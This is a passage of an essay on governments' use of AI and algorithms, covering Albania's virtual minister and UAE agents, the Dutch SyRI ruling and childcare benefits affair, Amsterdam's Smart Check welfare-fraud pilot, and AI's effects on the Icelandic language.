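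Both arguments justify trying AI more than they justify giving up a safeguard for it. Albania can have software flag suspicious bids while a named official awards the contract and losing bidders keep their right to complain. The UAE can let AI agents grant permits instantly and send every proposed refusal to a person. If agents approved 95 percent of applications, officials would review only one in twenty, and most people would wait no longer than under full automation. Defenders of dropping human review would have to show that the remaining gain is large enough to matter. Neither government has published figures that would support this. Albania's planned savings, for example, come largely from central purchasing and from no longer asking firms for the same documents repeatedly, and neither change requires anyone to lose the right to complain.

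### Who agreed

Albanians gave collective consent to Rama's government but hardly to Diella, since they voted in May 2025 and Rama announced the virtual minister in September. Parliament then approved the whole cabinet in one vote, so deputies could not reject Diella without rejecting the government. The Constitutional Court requires a clear legal basis, which would give parliament a chance to debate what the system may do, although the Socialists have enough seats to pass an ordinary law alone. If the dissenting judges are right that only a human can be a minister, a real AI minister would need a constitutional amendment, which takes two-thirds of parliament, at least ten more seats than the Socialists won. The opposition could then block the appointment of a real AI minister, but not a series of smaller transfers of power made by ordinary law.

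The Albanian actress Anila Bisha agreed to lend her face and voice to an AI assistant, then learned from the television news that the government had made it a minister. She has sued, saying that she never agreed to this use and has been harassed because of it. Her complaint would apply to many public AI systems, since people who accept a tool for one purpose have not necessarily accepted it for others.

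In the UAE, the rulers of the seven emirates choose the president, and a partly elected council can only give advice on legislation. Citizens therefore had no vote that could stop the plan. Foreign residents, by common estimates nearly nine in ten of the population, have no vote at all. The best argument that they consent is that they chose to come and can leave, which is Locke's tacit consent. This argument has some force for a software engineer who compares offers from Dubai and Singapore in 2027 and knows that agents will handle her permits. It is much weaker for a labourer who borrowed money to come before the announcement, or for someone who was born in Sharjah and has never lived elsewhere. Their position is closer to that of Hume's passenger, who was carried aboard a ship asleep and can leave only by jumping into the sea.

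A defender of the Emirati system could answer that good service matters more to these residents than a vote, and that they would probably accept the plan if asked. That hypothetical consent depends on the service actually being good. The public can judge this more easily in Albania, where prosecutors investigated the agency, journalists asked what Diella did all day, and deputies took the government to court. These checks are far from perfect, since the court never ruled on the deputies' main complaint. But The Decoder's *The UAE wants half its government run by autonomous AI agents* notes that the Emirati agents will work in a country without democratic checks and with limited press freedom. A lack of scandal there may mean that the agents work well or that nobody could report their failures.

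The UAE could still get better evidence of consent without changing its constitution. When Mira opens in March 2027, the government could keep its staffed counters open and publish how many people choose each. A resident who uses Mira when she could see an official the same afternoon has shown that she prefers it. Closing the counters first would remove this evidence, because anyone who needed a permit would have to use Mira.

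## Dutch welfare-fraud algorithms and individual rights

Albania's Constitutional Court dismissed the case about Diella without ruling on its merits. In 2020, a Dutch court ruled on how far a government may intrude on individuals for a collective benefit, namely a reduction in welfare fraud. The case concerned SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*, or "risk indication system"), which linked government databases to pick out people worth investigating.

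### How SyRI worked

Dutch agencies were linking files long before SyRI had a legal basis in 2014. In a project that began in 2005, they compared the water use of people on social assistance in 65 municipalities with what these people had said about where and with whom they lived. SyRI could use far more data. The Hague District Court's judgment, *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), lists 17 categories, including work, taxes, fines, debts, housing, pensions, schooling and health insurance. The Council of State, which advises the government on new laws, had warned in 2014 that it was hard to think of any personal data the list left out.

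Suppose a woman in Rotterdam receives benefits as a single person. The city and the tax office ask the minister of social affairs to run a SyRI project in her neighbourhood. An agency combines the files, replaces names with codes and gives each person points for risk indicators, with more points for rarer ones. One sign of possible fraud is that two people on benefits have registered at different addresses but seem to live together. If the woman's total passes a threshold, the agency restores her name and sends her data to analysts at the labour inspectorate, who decide whether to file a risk report on her. Nobody has to tell her about the report, which can stay on a register for two years. It can't by itself justify cutting her benefit, but investigators can act on it and the police can ask for it.

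Of 21 completed projects that used SyRI or its forerunners between 2008 and 2014, 19 targeted particular neighbourhoods. Later projects covered parts of Rotterdam, Haarlem and Capelle aan den IJssel. The minister said these projects also aimed to improve living conditions and to offer care to people who avoided it. In court, the state confirmed that it had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts. Any savings would therefore have gone to taxpayers across the country, while only people in poorer areas risked being wrongly flagged.

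### The judgment step by step

Several civil rights groups sued the state, joined by FNV, the country's largest trade union federation. They relied mainly on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life, the home and correspondence. A state may interfere with this right only if it acts in accordance with the law, pursues one of the aims listed in the article, and does only what is "necessary in a democratic society". To decide the last point, courts assess proportionality, which includes whether the interference strikes a fair balance. Both sides agreed that SyRI interfered with private life. The court did not decide whether the legislation was clear enough to count as a proper legal basis, because it ruled against the state on other grounds.

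SyRI easily met Article 8's requirement of a legitimate aim. The article lists the country's economic well-being as one such aim, and the claimants did not dispute that fighting fraud serves it. The court added that social security depends on solidarity, which suffers when people claim money they have no right to.

The necessity test required a "pressing social need". The state put social security fraud at 153 million euros and welfare fraud at between 500 million and 1 billion. The claimants did not contest these figures, but argued that the SyRI projects had achieved nothing. The court replied that the state did not have to prove beforehand that the system worked. This seems too generous to the state, because it measures the system's benefit by the size of the problem, when recovering 1 million euros is worth the same whether total fraud is 10 million or 1 billion.

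The court found that the legislation failed on fair balance. The state had refused to disclose the risk model, its indicators or how it had validated them, saying that people would change their behaviour to avoid detection. The court could not check the state's assurance that SyRI was a simple decision tree comparing known facts. It also could not tell whether the model linked fraud to poverty or to a migration background, which was a real danger because the government used it only in certain districts. A person with a risk report against her could hardly defend herself without knowing what had produced it. The analysts' review did not solve this, because their method was also secret.

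The court also objected that each agency judged only whether its own files were necessary. No independent body reviewed all the files together beforehand, even though SyRI was designed to combine them. The court held that the provisions on SyRI had no binding effect, and the government did not appeal.

The judges found that the state had made it impossible to tell whether the harm to privacy was greater than the gain from catching fraud, and that the state had to bear the consequences. Proportionality, as they applied it, is less strict than Nozick's side constraints, since a public benefit can justify limiting the right. But it is stricter than adding up gains and losses, because even a large benefit does not excuse a government from showing that it has protected the people it investigates.

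### What the court did not forbid

The Hague District Court agreed with the state that governments should use new technology against fraud. It did not think risk profiles in themselves violated Article 8, and noted that Dutch judges had accepted them in earlier cases for limited sets of data with objective criteria. It also found that using SyRI only in problem districts was not necessarily disproportionate. A separate provision that lets agencies exchange data to fight fraud stayed in force, and the court did not order the state to publish the risk model or destroy the data.

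The court objected to secrecy without legal safeguards to compensate for it, and might have accepted secrecy with better safeguards. The state had a valid reason to keep the model secret. If people know that a particular pattern of bank deposits triggers an investigation, some will avoid the pattern and go on cheating. Parliament could, for instance, have let an independent body test the model in confidence, publish its error rates and hear complaints from people who were the subject of risk reports.

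### The childcare benefits affair

In January 2021 the Dutch government resigned over another campaign against fraud. The tax office had accused tens of thousands of parents of cheating on childcare benefit and had demanded the money back. It used its own risk model rather than SyRI. Most of the parents were migrants or the children of migrants, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that the model had unlawfully used nationality as a risk indicator.

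The law and the officials who applied it caused much of the harm in the affair, though people often blame the algorithm. Suppose a mother received 10,000 euros towards childcare that cost 12,000, and could prove that she had paid all but 200 euros of her own share. The tax office read the law to mean that she could have to repay the full 10,000, and the highest administrative court upheld that reading until 2019. The algorithm might have selected her for a check, and would have been more likely to do so if she was not Dutch, but it did not determine the size of her debt or whether officials ignored her explanations. She would have owed just as much if officials had picked her at random. Under a milder law, the same biased selection would still have been discrimination, but most families would have had to do some paperwork instead of losing their savings.

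*Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2026), the state secretary's July letter to parliament, gives five criteria for deciding whether officials treated a parent with bias. The criteria are whether officials stopped the benefit without looking at the individual case, demanded too many documents, ran a "zero tolerance" investigation, failed to ask for missing information, or cut the benefit over the slightest irregularity. All five describe what officials did, so the number of recognised victims cannot show how many of them the algorithm had selected.

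In the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), the government told members of the lower house that there were 43,753 recognised victims at the end of 2025, more than early reports suggested. Each is entitled to at least 30,000 euros, and the average after a full assessment is about 40,400 euros. The newspaper NRC reported in June 2026 that at least 20,000 parents had received compensation wrongly. The state secretary rejected this because the records NRC relied on show that the tax office sent a standard letter, but not how the parents responded. She also declined to reassess anyone, so the dispute will probably remain unsettled.

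The whole recovery operation had cost 6.9 billion euros by the end of 2025, out of a budget of 11.3 billion. That budget is more than eleven times the highest figure the state gave for welfare fraud in the SyRI case. The two figures concern different benefits, but they suggest that careless enforcement can cost taxpayers more than the fraud it is meant to stop.

Compensation has also been slow and unreliable. About a third of the recognised victims, 14,805 parents, failed a quick first check and were recognised only after a full assessment. Judges set the compensation office 17,937 deadlines, and it missed 14,083. In June 2026 the Council of State, which is also the highest administrative court, concluded that fines for delay no longer worked as an incentive. A promise to compensate people who lose from a policy makes many such policies look fairer, but it is therefore worth much less than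 a safeguard that prevents the loss.

### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair algorithm

Amsterdam began designing a system called Smart Check in 2019 and wanted to avoid the mistakes of earlier projects. When someone applied for welfare, a caseworker decided whether to send the application to investigators, who could demand bank records or visit the applicant's home. Investigators found nothing wrong in more than half of these cases. The city hoped that an algorithm would send fewer people to the investigators and find more real errors among them. It projected savings of 2.4 million euros a year and thought it could keep up to 125 people out of debt collection by catching mistakes before it paid out money it would later have to reclaim.

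Smart Check gave each applicant a risk score based on 15 characteristics, such as earlier benefits, assets and the number of registered addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided stand-ins for ethnicity such as postcodes. They used an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that shows how much each characteristic adds to a score. If the system flagged an application, one employee would check the flag, another would investigate and a third would decide on the application, according to *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry for the system in the Algorithm Register. A judge could have examined this system in a way that was impossible with SyRI.

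The model learned from about 3,400 past investigations, so it could also learn the investigators' prejudices. The city tested whether the model wrongly flagged some groups more than others. This requires a definition of fairness, and sensible definitions conflict. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives error rates for the first version of the model. Out of every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, it flagged 530, of whom 177 had done nothing that warranted investigation. Out of every 1,000 Dutch applicants, it flagged 346, of whom 137 were false alarms. A non-Dutch applicant was more likely to face a needless investigation (17.7 percent against 13.7). But among flagged applicants, the Dutch were more likely to be innocent (39.6 percent against 33.3).

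Amsterdam decided to equalise the first pair of figures because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. In training, its data scientists gave less weight to past cases in which a person with a non-Western nationality had made real errors, and more weight to those in which a Western applicant had. In tests, this removed most of the difference between nationalities. It also widened the gap in the second pair, which is mathematically unavoidable when the groups make real errors at different rates, and left full-time parents worse off relative to other applicants.

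In internal tests, the reweighted model was 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers, so the city piloted it in 2023 on nearly 1,600 real applications, with consequences for the people it flagged. During the pilot, the bias came back in the opposite direction.

| Who did the screening | Nationality more often wrongly flagged | Sex more often wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
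| First model, in tests | Non-Dutch, by 30 percent | Men, by 14 percent |
| Reweighted model, in tests | About equal | Men |
| Reweighted model, in the pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22 percent |

The model also led to more investigations instead of fewer, and was hardly any better than caseworkers at finding applications that warranted investigation. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the city set the threshold for flagging applications too low. More than half of the cases in the training data had warranted investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 percent of people. A higher threshold would have reduced investigations, but a threshold set too low would not explain why the bias had reversed.

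In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. The project team had wanted about one more year to improve the model. Groot Wassink later said he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with so much bias. The city estimated that it had spent about 500,000 euros on the project, plus 35,000 euros for the consultancy Deloitte.

### The case for screening

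Amsterdam still has to choose whom to investigate, and every method harms some people. Until 2007 it visited every applicant at home, which treated everyone alike but intruded on thousands of honest people. A random sample would treat groups equally but miss most errors. The city has gone back to relying on its caseworkers, who, according to its own analysis, wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals more often. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, told the Pulitzer Center reporters that returning to the old process was also a decision, and that this process had its own biases.

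The city discovered its caseworkers' bias only because it was building an algorithm and needed something to compare it with. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asks why people hold AI to a higher standard than human officials, when nobody had tried to correct the officials systematically. A model's errors are easier to measure than officials' errors, and its designers can change it much faster than a city can retrain a whole department. The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but postponed it several times.

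These are good reasons to keep developing such systems, but they don't show that Smart Check was ready. A biased model affects every application, not just the share that one caseworker handles. The pilot also showed that a model can pass a fairness test on past applications and fail on new ones. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, pointed out that correcting for nationality does not ensure fair treatment of, say, migrant women, and that bias is harder to detect in smaller groups.

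Amsterdam's failure is more informative than others because the city tested carefully. It looked for bias, found it and stopped within months. By contrast, reporters found that Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model was biased against women, parents and people who were not native Dutch speakers, and Rotterdam admitted it had never tested whether the model flagged vulnerable groups too often.

### Should the recipients' refusal have counted for more?

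The people most affected had asked the city to stop much earlier. Amsterdam's Participation Council, whose 15 members included benefit recipients and their advocates, first heard about Smart Check in the autumn of 2021. Its comments led the city to drop some variables, including age. In March 2022, after three meetings, the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should end. It considered the algorithm disproportionate because only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent.

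On that figure, 30 out of every 1,000 applications are fraudulent. If caseworkers flag about 70, they investigate at least 40 people who have committed no fraud, though some of these will have made honest mistakes worth correcting. The Participation Council saw the low rate of fraud as a reason not to score everyone, while the city saw it as a reason to find a better way of choosing which applications to flag.

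The taxpayers' gain of 2.4 million euros a year comes to less than 3 euros for each of Amsterdam's more than 900,000 residents, while someone who is investigated needlessly may wait weeks for money to buy food. Under Scanlon's original test, which counts only the greatest individual complaint, that person's complaint would easily outweigh any taxpayer's. But if Smart Check had worked as planned, fewer honest applicants would have faced investigators, and up to 125 people a year would have avoided debt. Refusing the system could therefore also harm welfare recipients, and the council could not ask the people the system would have spared, because nobody knew who they were.

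Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the council would never have agreed because its members were too emotional about the benefits system and feared another scandal. But their distrust was reasonable after the government had wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents, and it was probably not unusual. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes a study of benefit recipients in which offering a right of appeal raised trust in AI only slightly and did not change their basic rejection of it.

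The refusal should have been enough to stop the pilot, but not all further research. The city had already tested the first model on past applications, with investigators rechecking the flagged ones at no risk to the applicants. It could have kept testing this way until it had strong evidence that the system would reduce needless investigations, and then asked the council again. A permanent veto would be harder to defend, because if a later model reliably halved the number of honest people under investigation, 15 representatives would need a very good reason to deny them that protection.

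Instead, the city went ahead without the agreement of the recipients or their elected representatives. City councillors heard about the pilot only in the month it was due to start, and one of them, Elisabeth IJmker, felt that officials were informing the council rather than asking it to vote. In January 2024 the city council abolished the Participation Council. The published decision (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024) cites as its reason an evaluation that found the arrangement was not working properly, and does not mention Smart Check. Six months later, Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024) credited the Participation Council with "valuable input", a description that fits its early comments better than its request to stop.

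De Zwart suggested that the city build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but don't apply for it. Recipients would have much less reason to refuse this, even if it used the same data and made as many errors, because a false alarm would lead to an unnecessary letter rather than an investigation. They may have been refusing the purpose of the fraud system more than its technology.

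### The law in 2026

As of 2026, Dutch authorities may still use risk profiling in welfare if they have a legal basis and can show that the intrusion is proportionate. European data protection law generally forbids fully automated decisions that seriously affect a person, though it allows exceptions. Smart Check, which had a published design and left decisions to people, would have had a much better chance in court than SyRI. The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, phases in duties for high-risk systems, including those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits. Governments will have to register such systems.

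Parliament has also given some data-sharing a firmer legal basis through the Data Processing by Partnerships Act, which took effect on 1 March 2025. The act covers only four existing partnerships, which work on organised crime, money laundering and related matters of care and safety, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Entry into effect of the Data Processing by Partnerships Act* (2024). The Dutch technology magazine Computable reports that people receive a notice when the partners exchange their data, a protection that SyRI lacked. FNV and the National Clients' Council, which represents benefit recipients, still fear that the act will lead to new benefits affairs.

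In late 2025 the government consulted the public on a proposed law about testing algorithms. In its consultation paper on Internetconsultatie.nl, it acknowledges that algorithmic risk profiling has harmed citizens and damaged their trust in the democratic state. Compulsory testing would help most where a city would otherwise do none, as in Rotterdam, but it would not by itself give welfare recipients more power to refuse. Dutch law requires municipalities to involve recipients in carrying out welfare policy, but a city may hear their objections and go ahead anyway, as Amsterdam did.

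## The Icelandic language and AI built mainly on English

Amsterdam's fraud algorithm had an official who could stop it, but there may be no such official when AI contributes to a language's decline. Iceland has about 400,000 people, and very few others speak Icelandic. In November 2025 a former prime minister, Katrín Jakobsdóttir, told the Guardian that the language could disappear in as little as a generation as AI and English spread. She said Icelanders were reading more English and less Icelandic, and that the way companies train language models was making matters worse. While in office, she had called the preservation of the language a question of "our sovereignty, identity and keeping to the roots of our people", as quoted in ArcticToday's *The land of AI and fire*.

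Researchers have documented the spread of English in Iceland well, but AI's part in it is much less certain. A country that blames chatbots for the effects of video games and tourism will spend money on the wrong remedy.

### How AI could displace a language

The argument that AI threatens Icelandic has five steps.

1. Developers train their models mostly on English text.
2. The models therefore work better in English than in Icelandic.
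3. Icelanders notice this and use English with them.
4. English takes over the parts of life in which people rely on AI, such as studying or office work. This is domain loss.
5. People write less in Icelandic, so developers have less new Icelandic text to train on, and the models fall further behind in it.

Icelandic can decline in this sequence without anyone wanting it to, because people's small, sensible choices add up, as they did with the railway to Ithaca.

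English dominates the training data. OpenAI acknowledges that most of the text behind its GPT models is in English and other major languages, and that the models are less capable in smaller ones. In *The Icelandic Approach* (2024), Iceland's Ministry of Culture and Business Affairs complains of the same problem across the industry.

The gap in quality is real too, but it has narrowed. In *Icelandic Math Eval* (2026), GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored between 81 and 93 percent on problems from Icelandic mathematics competitions, although accuracy dropped to 43 percent on the hardest. A model that can do this understands a good deal of Icelandic. Writing it well is a different skill, and newer models are not always better at it. In 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet still handled Icelandic better than the more recent Claude 4 models. Similarly, Údarás na Gaeltachta's *Irish-language AI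 leaderboard adds four new models, including Claude Opus 4.8* reports that Google's Gemini 3 Flash did better in Irish than the larger Gemini 3 Pro. Speakers of small languages therefore can't assume that every improvement for English speakers will reach them.

The quality of a model's Icelandic is also hard to measure. Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues (2026), in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, checked samples from twelve tests that developers use for this purpose. Many of the questions were uncorrected machine translations from English. In one such test, none of the 250 sampled questions was valid, and in another fewer than one in ten was. Even a test that professional translators had supposedly produced by hand included a question whose correct answer was the country Turkey, but the Icelandic version gave *kalkúnn*, the bird. A model with excellent Icelandic might get that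 question wrong. Ingimundarson and colleagues warn that developers who tune their models to such tests may also teach them unnatural Icelandic.

There is little direct evidence about which language Icelanders use with chatbots, so the claim that they switch to English is mostly conjecture. They certainly switch with people who are learning Icelandic. In DV's *Bendir á algengan ósið Íslendinga* (2026), Guðlaug Stella Brynjólfsdóttir, who teaches Icelandic as a second language, complains that Icelanders change to English as soon as somebody has an accent or searches for a word. They mean it kindly, and one short conversation hardly matters, but learners end up with few chances to practise.

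The Belgian philosopher Philippe Van Parijs explains such switches by how well the weakest speaker of each language knows it. People tend to pick the language in which the weakest speaker's level is highest. Suppose an Icelander scores 10 out of 10 in Icelandic and 8 in English, while a newcomer from Poland scores 3 and 6. The lower score is 3 in Icelandic and 6 in English, so they speak English.

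If a chatbot takes the newcomer's place and scores 10 in English and 7 in Icelandic, the lower of the two speakers' scores is 7 in Icelandic and 8 in English, the 8 being the Icelander's own. She therefore types in English. If the developer raises the chatbot's Icelandic to 9, she has reason to switch back. On this reasoning, a model's Icelandic only has to be better than the user's English, even if it remains worse than the model's own English. This becomes harder to achieve as young people's English improves.

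Young people's English is improving fast, and their attachment to Icelandic may be weaker than older people's. In a national study that predates chatbots, researchers at the University of Iceland found that children were exposed to a considerable amount of English and started using phones and computers much earlier than children had a few years before. Younger people also felt less positive about Icelandic than older people did, though attitudes to both languages were usually good. Teenagers of 13 to 16 associated English with entertainment and foreign travel, and Icelandic with schoolwork and "correct" usage. A chatbot that helps with homework could strengthen either association, depending on which language the pupil uses with it.

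To study whether all this English harms children's Icelandic, Sigurjónsdóttir, Nowenstein and colleagues (2020) asked two questions in *Contact without Contact*. The first was whether English on screens reduces the amount of Icelandic that children take in. The second was whether any such reduction is large enough to predict differences in their vocabulary and grammar. A child hears less Icelandic if she watches English videos instead of talking to her grandmother, but not if she would otherwise have been playing alone. Researchers would need to ask the same two questions about AI, since chatbots, unlike videos, respond to the child.

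Icelandic was at risk of losing whole areas of use to English, known as domain loss, long before AI. According to A*Desk's *Englic or the pervasiveness of English in Iceland*, before the 2008 banking crisis one university considered ending all teaching in Icelandic, and some people in banking wanted English as their working language. So far there is no clear case of AI causing domain loss in Icelandic. Such a case is most likely to be found in jobs where people already read mostly English, such as programming and scientific research.

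The shortage of new text is the most speculative part of the argument. Developers can fill gaps with text that machines have written or translated, though Ingimundarson and colleagues warn that its errors may then pass from one generation of models to the next. Researchers are also learning to train models more efficiently. *Beyond IceBERT* (2026) describes a set of models that analyse Icelandic text, for example by finding names or grammatical errors. One of them processed 60 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in training, against about 215 billion for an older model, yet did better at half the tasks and about as well at the rest. This makes a small supply of text less of a handicap, but it would not help with new vocabulary, because a model can't learn the Icelandic word for a new illness if doctors never coin one.

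### What the reading scores can't show

Test results released in September 2026 seemed to confirm the danger. In the 2025 round of PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, only 56 percent of Icelandic pupils reached basic proficiency in reading, compared with an average of 69 percent across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. DV's *Sláandi niðurstöður í PISA* (2026) reports that the Icelandic figure had fallen by 22 percentage points since 2015, the largest decline of any country.

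The dates rule out AI as the main cause, because 18 of the 22 points were lost by the 2022 round, which pupils took some months before ChatGPT came out. The last four are also hard to attribute to AI, since the OECD's *PISA 2025 Results* describes particularly steep falls in reading across its member countries, many of which have languages with far more speakers than Icelandic.

Immigration explains little of the recent fall either. Arnardóttir (2026), in *Aðeins um 28 prósent innflytjenda með grunnfærni í lesskilningi*, reports that only 28 percent of pupils from immigrant families reached the basic level, and that their share of those tested rose from 7.4 to 10.1 percent between the two rounds. If they make up a tenth of the pupils, about 59 percent of the others must have reached that level. The 2.7-point rise in their share would then lower the national figure by less than one point,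 so most of the decline is among children who grew up with Icelandic.

Weak reading could still make AI more dangerous to Icelandic. A 15-year-old who struggles with a page of Icelandic may ask a chatbot to summarise it, or look for an easier version in English, and so get even less practice. Nobody has shown that this is happening on a large scale. *Niðurstöður PISA „rauða spjaldið í námsárangri* (Diego, 2026) reports that the education minister has promised more time for core subjects and restrictions on phones. These measures seem better aimed at the known problem than any AI policy would be.

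### What the state has paid for

Iceland began preparing early, starting its first large programme for language technology in 2019 with a plan to spend roughly 2 billion krónur (about 14 million euros) over five years. The programme funded speech recognition, synthetic voices, machine translation, spelling and grammar checking, and the collections of text and recordings they all require. The Government of Iceland's *Language Technology Programme for Icelandic 2024-2026* (2024) proposed further funding and a study of whether to set up a national institute for language technology and AI.

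The programme at first aimed to protect the language. In Vísir's *Almannarómur um gervigreind*, the national language technology centre, Almannarómur, says the programme turned out to be a key condition for Iceland to take part in the AI revolution on its own terms, because the position of a small language is hard to separate from the state of its technology. Almannarómur considers the work one of Iceland's clearest technological successes, though it helps to run the work and so is not a neutral judge. Still, nobody could have built these collections quickly when chatbots arrived.

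Officials also saw that domestic software would not be enough, because Icelandic had to work in the applications people already used. Iceland approached the large companies, and in 2023 OpenAI worked with the government and the Icelandic firm Miðeind to improve GPT-4's Icelandic with the help of local volunteers. Almannarómur's director said that Iceland hoped to open the way for other small languages and avoid an "AI divide".

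The City of Reykjavík's *Automated translation* reports that city staff now write for the website entirely in Icelandic, while a language model produces the English version and a translator reviews it. Until 2023, the city used an older kind of machine translation that needed so much correction that only the most-read pages were translated. By 2025 it was translating nearly everything except the minutes of meetings. Miðeind reported in November 2025 that its writing and language service, Málstaður, had 20,000 users, equal to about 5 percent of the population. That is impressive for a specialised tool but far from everyone who writes.

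The programme was funded to get Icelanders to read, write or speak more Icelandic than they otherwise would. These figures show that the technology works and that some people use it, but not that the programme has had this effect. The work is also unfinished. All Things Nordic's *Icelandic Language Day 2026* (2026) still lists AI and the operating systems of ordinary devices among the language's challenges. In October 2026 a government-appointed group made 69 more proposals on AI, and Iceland Review's *Iceland AI Report Sets Out 69 Proposals for Schools, Language and Government* (2026) mentions copyright and data alongside schools and language technology.

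Copyright matters because Iceland has little bargaining power. The country funds the collection of Icelandic text and speech, and foreign companies can use much of it to improve products that they then sell to Icelanders. Some communities with small languages refuse to share recordings on such terms. Iceland has mostly judged that having its language left out would be worse, and it may be right, since it has so few customers to offer.

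### The school pilot

On 4 November 2025, Anthropic and Iceland's education ministry announced that hundreds of teachers would get access to Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to help them prepare lessons (Anthropic, 2025). Anthropic called this one of the world's first comprehensive national pilots of AI in education, and its head of public sector work said the company was committed to supporting teachers as they "safeguard the Icelandic language".

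The project was smaller than this suggested. *Iceland's AI Pilot in Education*, by the European teachers' union federation ETUCE, objects to misleading publicity and reports that the pilot ran for six months, from October 2025 to April 2026, and covered about 7 percent of primary and secondary teachers. Around 300 teachers of younger pupils received Google's Gemini, and about 260 in upper secondary and vocational schools received Claude. Teachers volunteered, could use the tools as little as they liked, and only had to complete a short survey every few weeks. The education directorate described the project as a way to judge the tools' possible effects before anyone decided whether to adopt them.

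This is a much better way to obtain consent than Amsterdam's. The teachers' union helped with the design and recruited participants, and those testing the tools could stop. Pupils had less say, though the tools affected their lessons. In Vísir's *Er Ísland að undirbúa nemendur fyrir framtíðina?*, a young Icelander who interviewed pupils about AI writes that some schools banned it while others encouraged it without proper guidance.

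The same article reports that teachers and staff at the directorate thought the pilot had gone very well. But volunteers are more likely than other teachers to enjoy new software, and their satisfaction doesn't show whether pupils learned more or how good the Icelandic was. To test the quality of the Icelandic, the directorate could give Icelandic teachers worksheets from lessons made with and without AI, and ask them to mark unnatural phrases without knowing which was which. It could also record how often teachers wrote their requests in English. If they often did, the project would be moving part of their work into English, even though pupils still received Icelandic worksheets.

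### What would be lost

Philosophers disagree about whether anything of value would be lost if the pessimists were right and Icelanders were living well in English a hundred years from now. They also disagree about who would have grounds to complain.

In *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995), the Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka starts from individual freedom. He argues that people need options to choose between, and that their culture supplies these options and gives them meaning. In Iceland, becoming a fisherman, a priest or a poet carries particular stories and expectations, which people learn through a shared language. Culture is therefore a context of choice, and the state may protect it for the sake of the people who choose. Kymlicka accepts that cultures change. Quebec's way of life changed enormously when it turned away from the Catholic Church in the 1960s, but it remained a French-speaking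 society in which people could make their choices.

On this view, an Icelander of 60 with poor English has a strong complaint if her bank, her doctor and her employer all switch to English. Her great-grandchildren have a weaker one, since they would have a context of choice in English. Kymlicka partly answers this by comparing a move from one culture to another to a vow of poverty, which some people choose but nobody can demand of them. That argument protects every generation that still has Icelandic as its own language. It helps less if each generation grows up slightly less attached to Icelandic than the one before, and nobody ever has to make the whole move.

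In his essay *The Politics of Recognition* (1992), Charles Taylor defends Quebec's language laws, which kept French-speaking and immigrant parents from choosing English-language state schools and required larger firms to operate in French. These laws serve people who already speak French and also try to ensure that there will be French speakers in the future. Taylor thinks a liberal society may adopt this goal as long as it protects fundamental rights, such as free speech and a fair trial. He distinguishes these from lesser privileges, such as putting up a shop sign in any language.

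Icelandic politicians are having a similar argument. The law already requires advertisements to be in Icelandic unless they address only foreign customers, and Sigurðsson (2026), in *„Að bilast“ yfir útlensku í almannarými*, reports that the opposition member of parliament Snorri Másson planned a bill to remove the exception. Taylor could accept such a bill. A law that stopped teenagers from using chatbots in English would be much harder to defend, because it would limit what they could read and ask. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas objected to Taylor's whole approach, arguing that a state can't conserve a culture as ecologists conserve a species. In his view, a culture stays alive only if its members remain free to examine it and leave it, so the most a state can do is make it possible for them to continue it.

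The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron doubts that people need a culture of their own. In *Minority Cultures and the Cosmopolitan Alternative* (1992), he points out that modern people build their lives from many sources. A child may grow up with Bible stories, Roman myths and the Grimms' fairy tales, and nobody thinks she is confused. People need meaningful options, but these need not all come from one culture. An Icelandic teenager who reads the sagas at school and plays American games in the evening already lives as Waldron describes, apparently without harm.

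Kymlicka replied that people usually borrow from other cultures through their own language. English-speaking children know the Grimms' tales because somebody translated them. This reply is persuasive in Iceland's case. People can mix foods, myths and music freely, but a conversation has to be in some language, and if everybody's conversations end up in English, there is less to mix. Still, Waldron's argument refutes the idea that Icelandic culture must be pure to survive. It also counts against making living people worse off for the language's sake, because some of them could live good lives without it.

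Van Parijs accepts much of this and is mainly interested in fairness. In *Linguistic Justice for Europe and for the World* (2011), he welcomes English as a common language because people from different countries need one to argue, trade and organise together. But he thinks its spread is unfair in two ways. First, Icelanders spend years learning English, while native English speakers gain people to talk to without contributing anything. He thinks those who benefit should share the cost. Second, when everyone must always adapt to the same people's language, it suggests that the others' languages matter less. To remedy this, he would give each language community a territory where its language comes first in schools and public life, if its members are willing to bear the cost.

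This position seems to suit Iceland best. It doesn't require Icelanders to regret their good English, and a territorial rule is easy to apply on an island with one national language. By the same reasoning about costs, AI companies should pay towards Icelandic data, since Icelanders now pay to learn English and then pay again to make the companies' products work in Icelandic. But a territorial rule protects a language less well than it did in 2011. A government can decide which language teachers speak in class, but a pupil in the same room can use an English-speaking tutor on her phone. Outside schools and offices, AI's Icelandic has to be good enough for people to choose it.

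### Whether Iceland has to choose

In the first invented offer, clinics had to use English because the AI system made the fewest mistakes in it. Reykjavík's website shows that this condition is often unnecessary, since the staff work in Icelandic and foreigners read English. Good translation could likewise let a doctor read foreign research, or a firm deal with customers abroad, in Icelandic. Snorri Másson hopes for this reason that machine translation will help the language. When a company says its system needs English, a careful government should therefore treat this as a claim about cost and ask for the price of an Icelandic version.

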